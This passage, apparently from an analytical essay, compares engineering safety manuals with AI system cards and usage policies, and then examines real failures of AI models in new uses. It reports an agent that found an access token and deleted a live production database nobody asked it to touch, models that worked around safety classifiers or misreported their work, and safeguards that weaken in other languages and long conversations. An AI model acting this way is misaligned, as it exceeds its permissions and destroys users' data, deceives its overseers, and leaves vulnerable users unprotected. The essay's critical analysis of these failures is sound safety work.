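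The letter does not apply to a changed component. The companies involved must analyse what the change affects and have the component accepted again as part of a project. An integrator that changes the software without the supplier's help takes over responsibility for meeting the objectives.

FAA also covers problems that appear later. The supplier must keep a list of every company that buys or uses the component, integrators must report problems in service, and a new integrator must look into earlier experience with the component before using it. This could help when nobody had written an assumption down. If one truck maker discovered the lift-axle problem, the supplier would know which others to warn.

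The German and American guidance disagree on whether aviation projects may keep code they do not use. ZVEI writes that they have to remove it. The FAA's guidance, which is the better authority on the agency's own rules, allows *deactivated code*, provided that the supplier and integrator document how they keep it inactive and comply with DO-178B. It describes such code as a common issue because later projects often do not need every function.

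### Certificates and best-case figures

These methods depend on people reading the documents, but according to the 61508 Association, buyers often rely on certificates instead. IEC 61508 requires a safety manual but not a certificate, and the Association concludes that a component with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with the standard. Anyone may issue a certificate, and it may cover only a few clauses of the standard. Government-appointed bodies accredit some certifiers, but accreditation is voluntary and does not guarantee a good certificate.

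Even an accurate certificate can mislead, because its figures may describe a single, favourable application. A certificate for the speed unit might state a rate of 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, calculated for a steering lock. A truck maker that used this figure for exhaust cleaning would underestimate the rate by a factor of four. Certificates for configurable products can be more misleading, because they often give the highest safety level that any configuration can reach, although some configurations may reach none. The safety level also applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to actuator, so a high level for one component does not show that the function will reach it.

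The Association recommends short certificates that refer to an exact version of the manual, so that buyers have to look there for the details. It also tells assessors to check that the certified version is the one the integrator plans to use and that it suits the hardware and software tools. These precautions are sensible, but the Association gives no figures for how often buyers neglect the manual or how many accidents have resulted. ZVEI warns that integrators may have to carry out tests and other checks that the manual prescribes, and can easily overlook this effort when deciding whether to buy a component.

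### When the supplier has to cover every use

The supplier's part can also be harder than it looks. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a flat electric motor for electric vehicles, on which one of them had advised. Carmakers could install it in several ways:

- one motor for each wheel
- one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel
- one on the rear axle only
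- one for each rear wheel

The supplier had to analyse all of these uses, and McDermid and colleagues found this more complex than analysing one actual design.

If a single motor drives both rear wheels and stops, the car loses power but the two wheels slow down together. If each rear wheel has its own motor and one stops, the other keeps pushing and the car may pull to one side. Whether the driver can correct this depends on the speed, the steering and how quickly the remaining motors react, none of which the motor's supplier controls.

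The example is one team's experience, and McDermid and colleagues do not report how much extra work it caused. Their observation still fits how assume-guarantee contracts work. A supplier that places fewer conditions on the environment has to make its guarantee hold in more environments. A supplier could make the analysis much easier by approving the motor only for use on a rear axle. Carmakers that wanted a motor in each wheel would have to do the missing analysis themselves or buy a different motor.

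## Model cards and usage policies compared with safety manuals

The supplier of the electric motor had four installations to analyse, but nobody could list every use of a *general-purpose AI model*. The European Union's AI Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different systems. The model's developer is the supplier, and a company that builds a product on the model, such as a tutoring service or a tool for summarising hospital records, is the integrator. The integrator usually sends text over the internet to the developer's computers and gets text back. Most of what it knows about the model comes from its own tests and the developer's documents.

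### The documents

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the *model card*, a short summary of a model's intended uses and its performance across different conditions and groups of people. Developers of the most capable models now publish *system cards*, which are longer and also cover the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September and has more than 200 pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days later. Both companies released successors in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2, each with a new card. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful change in the opening section of Anthropic's new card. In the September card, that section covered training, versions and outside testing.

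A *usage policy* sets out what customers may and may not do with a model. Anthropic's card refers readers to the company's usage policy for prohibited uses and the requirements for high-risk ones. Interface documentation explains how to connect to the model and get good results from it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* covers the model's known tendencies and suggests text for the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an integrator gives the model before any user input.

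In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers to give integrators documentation that conveys a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, includes a Model Documentation Form that marks which entries go to integrators and which only to regulators.

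The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents in eleven items. They include the model's intended tasks, the systems it can go into, its usage policy, its architecture and size, the format of its inputs and outputs, and its training data. None of the items covers how the model fails or how often. A developer could reasonably treat failures as part of the "limitations" in Article 53, but the list doesn't require this.

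The Act expects conditions of use to be specified for AI systems, whose *intended purpose* includes "the specific context and conditions of use", according to the definitions in an annotated copy of *Annex XII*. A model's developer has to describe only the intended tasks and the kinds of system that can contain the model.

### Nine items compared

| Item | In a safety manual | In the AI documents of late 2026 |
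|---|---|---|
| Intended function | A specified safety function | Broad purposes, such as hard technical problems or everyday work |
| Failure modes | Each way the output can be wrong | Many tendencies found in tests, often described relative to an earlier model |
| Failure rates and their conditions | A rate for each hardware failure, within stated limits | Many test results, mostly on deliberately difficult cases |
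| Restrictions on use | Operating conditions | Forbidden or regulated purposes |
| Safeguards the integrator must add | Checks that other equipment must make | Professional review for some uses; suggested text for the system prompt |
| Exact version covered | Hardware revision and software release | A named model, usually its final snapshot from training |
| Design assumptions | Stated so that the integrator can check them | Scattered through descriptions of tests |
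| Justification | Tests or analysis that an assessor can examine | Tests, mostly by the developer; outside assessments, mainly of severe risks |
| Fault notification | Whom to tell about dangerous failures | Change logs and a support page |

Much of the rest of the table follows from the first row. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the models as designed for the most daunting technical challenges. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for a customer's "hardest projects" and Sol for everyday work. These descriptions are fair, but an engineer can't tell from them what would count as a failure. The truck's speed unit, by contrast, has failed if it reports zero while the truck is moving. "Everyday work" provides no such test, so somebody has to define failure separately for every use.

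### Many failures, few usable rates

The cards describe many failure modes, in places more candidly than a component supplier would. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, declines to answer factual questions from memory less often than its predecessor, and so gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. Mowshowitz quotes a passage on Mythos 5.2 about "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature of only shallow relevance. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's November card, reproduces OpenAI's finding that the new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. This finding is relevant to an integrator who plans to let a model report on overnight maintenance jobs.

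Many of these findings, however, are comparisons, such as "more often than the last model." A customer can turn that into an error rate only if it used the last model and counted its mistakes.

Where OpenAI does give numbers, it often warns against reading them as failure rates. It built its main set of safety tests around conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding ideally, and it states that the error rates do not represent average use. Its factual tests use conversations that users had flagged as wrong. Hard cases are a sensible choice for comparing a new model with the old one, but the operational profile of these tests does not match any customer's use.

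A few figures do come from ordinary work. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that the model rarely worked around safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, an integrator with a million completions a day would see fewer than 100 cases daily, but the rate may not carry over, since Anthropic's staff do a particular kind of work with particular tools. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as with the previous model. It likewise cautioned that internal and external use differ too much for the result to measure safety outside the company.

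### Permission to give medical advice

A safety manual states the conditions under which a technical claim holds, whereas a usage policy states what the customer is allowed to do. The two can look alike because both restrict use, but a usage policy may not cover whether the model performs the permitted tasks well.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 listed healthcare among its high-risk uses. If a product gave advice that directly affected individuals, a qualified professional had to review the advice first, and the customer had to disclose that AI was involved. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

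Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft replies to patients' questions about their medicines, and a doctor approves each reply before it goes out. Both policies allow this, but the clinic can't learn from either one whether the model gets doses right for a child with kidney disease, or whether it detects when a patient's list of medicines is incomplete. The clinic could comply fully and still be using the model for a task it does badly. Conversely, a service that answered patients directly, with no professional involved, would break the rules even if careful trials had shown it to be more accurate than the doctors.

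The clinic has to look in the system card for evidence of performance. The most relevant figures there come from HealthBench, a public test that grades answers against criteria written by physicians. OpenAI recommends a version called HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses, and reports scores of 64.7 out of 100 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Long answers tend to meet more of the criteria, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment. The deduction is (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 × 1.47, or about 3.5 points, which gives 64.7. Answers also lose points for leaving out something useful, so a score of 64.7 doesn't mean that 35.3% of them are dangerous. The score supports the claim that Astra is better than Sol at this kind of question, but the clinic can't use it to work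 out how many of its replies would harm someone.

The policies require professional review but do not address how reliable it is. They assume that people will respond as expected, and a similar assumption failed on the 737 MAX. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinic sends 10,000 replies a year and one draft in 200 contains a serious error. If the doctors catch 90% of the 50 bad drafts, five reach patients. If the doctors are busy, have come to trust the drafts and catch only half, 25 do.

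A safety manual for the same task might state that at most one draft in 200 contains a serious error, provided that the draft covers adult doses of 200 listed medicines and the prompt includes the patient's age, weight and current prescriptions. It might also require that the reviewing doctor see the source for each dose. The clinic could check each part against its own practice and would see at once that the claim does not cover children.

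### Safeguards that the developer's own products have

The descriptions of how developers ran their tests contain some of the most useful information for an integrator. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests on claude.ai, its own chat service. When OpenAI tested how often its models misrepresent their work, it left out the instructions against such deception that it includes in all its own products.

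An integrator writes its own system prompt. If it leaves these instructions out, it is using the model without a safeguard that the developer thought worth adding, much as AECL reused the Therac-20's routines without its interlocks. The comparison has limits, because the companies also train their models to behave safely without such instructions, and OpenAI's published results on deception are for models running without them. A safety manual would still state that the model needs these instructions, or an equivalent, for the results that follow to apply.

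OpenAI comes close to such a line in one set of tests. It had models work in realistic office software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments. It ran the tests with and without a *confirmation policy*, a text that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The figures are percentages.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
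|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Leaks of data | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

This is a list of failure modes with a rate for each under two stated conditions. The same safeguard cut the overall rate by 57% on Sol, the older model, but by only 12% on Astra, the newer one, where it had no effect on leaks. An integrator that measured the benefit on Sol and expected the same on Astra would have been wrong. In this case the error would have been harmless, because Astra's rate was already much lower without the safeguard.

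Anthropic's interface guide gives similar practical instructions. It warns that Fable 5.2 sometimes ends a long task before the work is done, more often at lower settings for *effort* (how much the model thinks), and it supplies text to counter this. It also advises integrators to retest effort settings when they change models, since "medium" or "high" can mean a different amount of thinking in each model. Of all the documents, this one is nearest in form to a safety manual, but it works as a troubleshooting guide. Anthropic tells readers to start with the section that matches what they observe, which assumes that they have already seen the fault and that it did little harm. The guide is also mostly about quality, speed and cost.

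The contents list of the Fable 5.1 card has no section for design assumptions in general. The AI Act requires developers to record key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", in their documentation for regulators (Annex XI), but not in their documentation for integrators (Annex XII).

### Which model the document covers

Like suppliers of safety components, the AI companies tie their documents to particular versions, but only partly. Anthropic states that its results come from the final snapshots of Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 unless it says otherwise, and notes which of the two it tested. This matters to integrators because most can buy only Fable, while a test of the underlying abilities may have used Mythos.

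OpenAI publishes new model cards far more often than component suppliers publish safety manuals. It published four in 75 days: the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a variant called GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. During that period, it also added appendices to the first card for two smaller models and a line of always-on agents. Separate cards are better than one card covering several models, but a small integrator would struggle to read them all, let alone repeat its own tests each time.

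A model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI says that its comparison figures for models already on sale may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the figures it published at launch. An integrator that recorded only "GPT-5.6 Sol" in its safety file would therefore not have identified which version it tested.

Corrections reach readers through change logs. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the original test. The wrong values had stood for 19 days. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5, published on 9 June, listed corrections two days later, including figures mislabelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable" and a result attributed to the wrong effort setting. The companies deserve credit for publishing these corrections. But a change log only helps readers who go back to check it, and the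 clinic that had compared HealthBench scores in the second week of September had no particular reason to do so.

AI developers can warn their users of faults more easily than most component suppliers can, because every integrator that connects to their servers has an account. The usage policy and support section of the Fable 5.1 card links to a support page. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither Annex XII nor the change logs cover telling every integrator that might have the same problem.

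### Who checks the claims

Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Fable 5.1 model card. Component suppliers also rely largely on their own tests, but an assessor has to be able to examine the evidence.

Outside testing of AI models has grown, and in at least one case it has changed a product. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, three weeks before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening when its external filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request on the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the complete product would not have revealed that one of its two layers of protection, the model's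 own refusals, was nearly missing.

Both companies went further that autumn by embedding outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the evaluators' reports. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

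This makes the justification stronger, since an evaluator with inside access can see failures that a company might leave out of its card. It is less clear how much this helps an integrator, because these organisations mostly study whether a model might deceive its overseers, escape control or help to cause a catastrophe, and no hospital's product depends directly on the answer.

The same is true of the companies' most careful written arguments. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then lists limitations. Its form is close to that of a safety case. It addresses catastrophic harm, and several of its claims concern the use of models inside Anthropic.

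### Measures of completeness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose, but not whether an integrator could build safely on that information. A team led from Stanford scores companies on 100 points about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed the questions and added companies, so it doesn't show that the same companies became a third less open.

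Smaller developers document their models much less thoroughly than the largest ones do. Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, studied cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Card writers usually filled in the training section. They most often left blank the section on environmental impact and the two sections an integrator needs most, limitations and evaluation.

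Even a very long card can omit basic facts. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release of Fable 5 in June 2026, lists the model's size, architecture and training data as undisclosed. All three are in Annex XII, which lists information the Act requires developers to give integrators. Developers can share it privately, so not publishing it doesn't prove a breach. The omission may not matter much for safety either, because knowing the number of parameters would not help the clinic decide whether to trust a dose.

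### Other readers, and what could be added

A system card's readers include researchers, journalists and regulators, and it has to record how a company decided to release a model, so it would be unfair to judge it simply as a failed safety manual. The contents of the Fable 5.1 card reflect this, with 27 pages assessing the model's own welfare, 49 assessing its alignment, and about one reporting results on healthcare tests. Mowshowitz remarks that much of the material in OpenAI's cards has to be there in case something goes wrong, and looks exactly as one would expect.

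That reply explains the cards but doesn't help the integrator. If the card is for other readers, another document has to state the conditions for safe use. At present, the integrator must assemble those conditions from the card, the policy and the interface guide.

Developers could close some of the gap by adding preconditions and postconditions to the cards, as Jézéquel and Meyer wanted for the conversion routine on Ariane 5. OpenAI's office tests already contain the material for one entry. Its precondition would be that the agent's instructions include the confirmation policy, and its postcondition would be that GPT-6 Astra produces an unwanted outcome in about 3% of tasks like those in the test. The integrator would still have to compare its own tasks with OpenAI's, because the 3% figure may not hold for different ones.

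Such entries would work best for conditions that a program or an engineer can verify, like the language of the input, the length of a document, the tools connected to the model, the effort setting and whether a given instruction is present. A condition like "the patient's case is routine" is harder to verify, because the clinic would need someone, or another model, to judge each question before the first model saw it, and that judgement could also be wrong.

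## Where general-purpose AI models fail as reused components do

The clinic that drafts replies about medicines is invented, but researchers and companies have documented real cases in which a general-purpose model met conditions that its developer or integrator had not allowed for. These cases fall into the same four groups as the accidents, though some fit better than others, and ordinary faults partly explain each case.

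| Kind of assumption | What people relied on | Who relied on it | Where somebody had written about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input range | Refusals learned mostly in English also work in other languages | Developers and integrators | Research papers and an industry brief, in general terms |
| External safeguard | A program that orders a deletion has a good reason to | A hosting company and its customer | Partly, in a blog post and the documentation |
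| Human response | Users tell a chatbot what it needs to know and recognise good advice | Developers and integrators | Partly, in a company's reply to critics |
| Running time | Safeguards work as well in long conversations as in short ones | Developer and integrators | The developer's blog, without a number |

### Refusals in other languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but most of the training methods and tests are meant for English and other languages with plenty of written text, according to the research review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). The review concludes that what a model learns this way does not transfer reliably to other languages.

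*AfriGuard* (2026) compared models' answers to the same prompts in ten African languages and in English translation. The models refused unsafe prompts less often in most of the African languages than in English, with some exceptions in Amharic and Swahili. Since both versions make the same request, the difference probably comes from the language or the translation rather than the subject.

The size of the gap depended on which of two programs the researchers used to classify answers as refusals. Both showed the gap, but the one they had developed themselves found more refusals in the African languages than the standard one did, perhaps partly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off. A safety test in a new language therefore also depends on an assumption about the range of its inputs.

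Government AI institutes, led by Singapore's, dealt with this problem by having people check the results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) tested two models in ten languages on five kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and violent crime. A third model judged the answers, and human annotators measured how often they disagreed with its judgments.

*LSR* (2026), a study of West African languages, cites earlier work in which safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of text, but by only 20% in languages with little. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 test prompts in both English and Hausa before this training. At those rates, training would leave 22 harmful answers in English and 32 in Hausa. An integrator in Nigeria that relied on the English result would get about 45% more harmful answers in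 Hausa than it expected.

Flight 501 is a fairly close match because in both cases a component's record came from a narrower range of inputs than the new use would supply, and nobody had tested the rest. If a developer's tests contain no Hausa, testing more English prompts can't bound the failure rate in Hausa. But the navigation unit shut down when a number exceeded 32,767, while a language model has no such sharp limit and keeps answering. Its safeguards also weaken by different amounts in different languages, so the developer would have to publish a failure rate for each language.

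Some of the difference may also arise because the model is poor at some languages. It may fail to understand a harmful request and write something useless, which would count as a failure to refuse even though it would help nobody do harm. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these replies from harmful ones.

Developers know about the general problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI companies, acknowledges that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little text. An integrator could have found this warning but could not have learned from it how a particular model behaves in Hausa. In March 2026, *LSR* reported that companies were deploying advanced AI in health and legal services in Nigeria and Ghana without safety evaluations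 in the languages people there use.

### An agent with a key to the live database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying it out. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he did (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones. Before that, the agent's own behaviour seems to have been the main safeguard for live data.

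A similar deletion in April 2026 is better documented, because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway, and its developers used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives this sequence:

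1. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file on the user's machine.
2. The token opened the customer's whole Railway account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its website did not make clear which one to choose.
3. The agent sent Railway's programming interface a single command to delete the storage volume that held the live database. Nobody had asked it to delete a database.
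4. The interface checked the token and deleted the volume at once.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups were gone too. Railway later explained that the backups had only appeared to be unavailable, and it restored all the data.

This closely resembles the Therac-25. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deleting the same volume through the programming interface involved no such delay. Until then, engineers had mostly used the interface through scripts they wrote in advance, so a person had normally decided what to delete before the command ran. An agent that chooses its own commands removes that safeguard. Railway's interface had therefore moved into a new environment as much as the AI model had. Abdelwahab comes close to this view when he writes that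 the interface's original assumptions "are getting stretched".

Poor access control can also explain much of the incident. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane himself blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He objected that one command could delete a volume without confirmation, that the backups were on the same volume as the data, and that the tokens were too powerful. A careless employee or a script with the wrong volume number could have done the same damage. The agent was still at fault, because it looked for a key and used it for something nobody had requested. The Therac-20's software also had a fault, but the machine's interlocks kept it harmless.

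A careful customer could have found some of this beforehand. Crane acknowledged that Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab's earlier Railway post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, promised customers a 48-hour grace period, but the sample code further down deletes a volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay. A reader could have learned that immediate deletion existed, but not that the programming interface used it. The model's documents would not have helped, because the missing delay was in Railway's product.

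Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the interface. This protects customers whatever the agent does, like the independent hardware that AECL eventually added to the Therac-25. Other companies apparently lack such precautions. In October 2026, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

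### Patients who describe their own symptoms

The best evidence on human responses comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might explain the symptoms.

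Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different AI model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
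|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group's answers included one. The models alone were right about the course of action in 56.3% of cases on average. People who used them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

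The table shows that, on average, the rate fell by about 26 percentage points when participants described the scenario in their own words, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

The first loss is partly a problem of input range, because the models received less information than the full scenario contained. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

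The second loss came from how participants responded to the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

Some bad outcomes came from ordinary component faults in the model rather than from the participants. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

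Standard tests would not have predicted the results. On some sets of medical exam questions, the models scored over 80%, while the people using them scored below 20% on the matching scenarios. When the researchers repeated the experiment with AI models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores were unrelated to those of real people on the same scenarios. The Ariane 5 project had a similar problem when it tested its launcher with a simulated navigation unit that behaved as the developers expected.

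The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But when the 2024 models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. Better medical knowledge could have added only about five points, so any large improvement would have to come from the conversation.

The trial is a looser match for the 737 MAX. Boeing relied on trained pilots to notice a wrong movement and correct it within seconds, whereas these participants had no training or deadline and had to give the model its information. Doctors who check a model's advice are closer to the pilots. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions, and the researchers had not told them that the model would sometimes be wrong. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but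 they also relied on it when it was wrong. That reliance matters for usage policies that require a professional to review medical advice.

OpenAI has stated one of its assumptions about users, though only in response to criticism. After it launched ChatGPT Health for the public in January 2026, researchers tested the service's advice on how urgently people needed care. Advisory Board (2026) reported that a spokesperson objected that the test did not reflect normal use, because OpenAI had designed the service for people who ask follow-up questions and provide more context. That is a reasonable design, but in the British trial only seven of 16 people added symptoms, which suggests that many users will not provide that context. The sample is small and the models were older, so the proportion may differ for ChatGPT Health.

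In an ordinary consultation, the doctor is responsible for getting the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 cases. An integrator can give the model the same responsibility. Google researchers tried this in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four questioned the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one, judged against diagnoses that users said they had received from a clinician.

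All five versions used a Gemini model, so the improvement came from the integrator's instructions. The improvement addresses only the first loss, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it. Only 1,228 participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, and these reports may contain errors. Still, the result suggests that the best remedy is often to stop depending on the human response, as Boeing did when it redesigned MCAS.

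### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, were suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had assisted in his death, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls 'Degrade,' As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. That month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that violated its safeguards many messages later.

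For each new reply, a chatbot's software sends the model the earlier messages again, so a long conversation gives the model a longer input but does not wear it out. Researchers can therefore test the effect of conversation length by giving a model the same recent messages with more or less of the earlier conversation in front of them.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on real transcripts from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. The models wrote the next reply at each point in excerpts of up to 20 messages, and another model judged the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% once the models were given 350 additional messages from the original conversation.

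One possible explanation is that the model imitated harmful replies in the earlier messages. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of conversation length. They estimated that each additional 100 messages made the models about 4 percentage points less likely to discourage harm and about 4 points more likely to show delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief. Length had no clear effect on flattery or on helping users do harm.

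The test has some weaknesses. Only excerpts from late in long conversations had 350 earlier messages, and these may have been harder cases. The earlier replies came mostly from GPT-4o, an older model, so each tested model continued a conversation it might have handled differently from the start. The judging model agreed with human annotators in about 78% of cases.

OpenAI warned about "long interactions" without specifying how long was too long, just as the Army had warned about "very long run times" before the Patriot failure at Dhahran. Any integrator could have read OpenAI's warning, but one building a companion app could not have used it to decide whether to end conversations after 50 messages or 500.

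In other respects the comparison is poor. The Patriot's clock was accurate when a crew switched it on, but the models in *DelusionEval* failed in 30.0% of cases even without the additional messages. That is almost three-quarters of the failure rate in the longer conversations, so most of the problem is an ordinary fault that has little to do with length. A Patriot crew also lost nothing by resetting the clock, whereas a model in a new chat may not know that the user mentioned suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI wrote that it was working on this problem too.

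Longer conversations also do not always make models less safe:

- *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that the choice of model was the strongest predictor of failure. In conversations with a deluded user, Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened in 67% of cases at the first sign of mild distress and reached its maximum by the eighth turn. Two smaller open models hardly ever intervened.
- *When Refusals Fail* (2025) gave AI agents very long inputs. Some refused harmful tasks more often as the input grew, and others less often.
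- *DailySafe* (2026) combined the messages of a conversation into a single request. If the back-and-forth itself were the problem, this should have helped, but safety scores rose for seven models and fell for nine.

What the user says may matter as much as how long the conversation lasts. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, some kinds of failure became 10 to 12 percentage points more common in chatbots without instructions about teenage users. These included overstepping limits on diagnosing mental illness and advising on medication.

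According to The Decoder, OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced further changes to address risks that emerge gradually. The 95% figure does not contradict *DelusionEval*, because the two tests used different conversations and definitions of failure.

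Some of OpenAI's other remedies are part of ChatGPT, not the model. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a system that passes sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer. A company that builds a companion app on an OpenAI model would have to provide its own equivalents.

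## Where general-purpose AI models differ from reused components

A general-purpose model also differs from the Ariane navigation unit or the Therac-25's software in ways that affect how dangerous it is to reuse. Most of these differences make it harder to tell in advance whether a model suits a new use, but a few make it possible to catch or correct an invalid assumption in ways that older components did not allow.

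### No complete specification

The Ariane 5 inquiry called for a declaration of limits, which would have been possible for the navigation unit because the limit that mattered concerned a single quantity, horizontal velocity.

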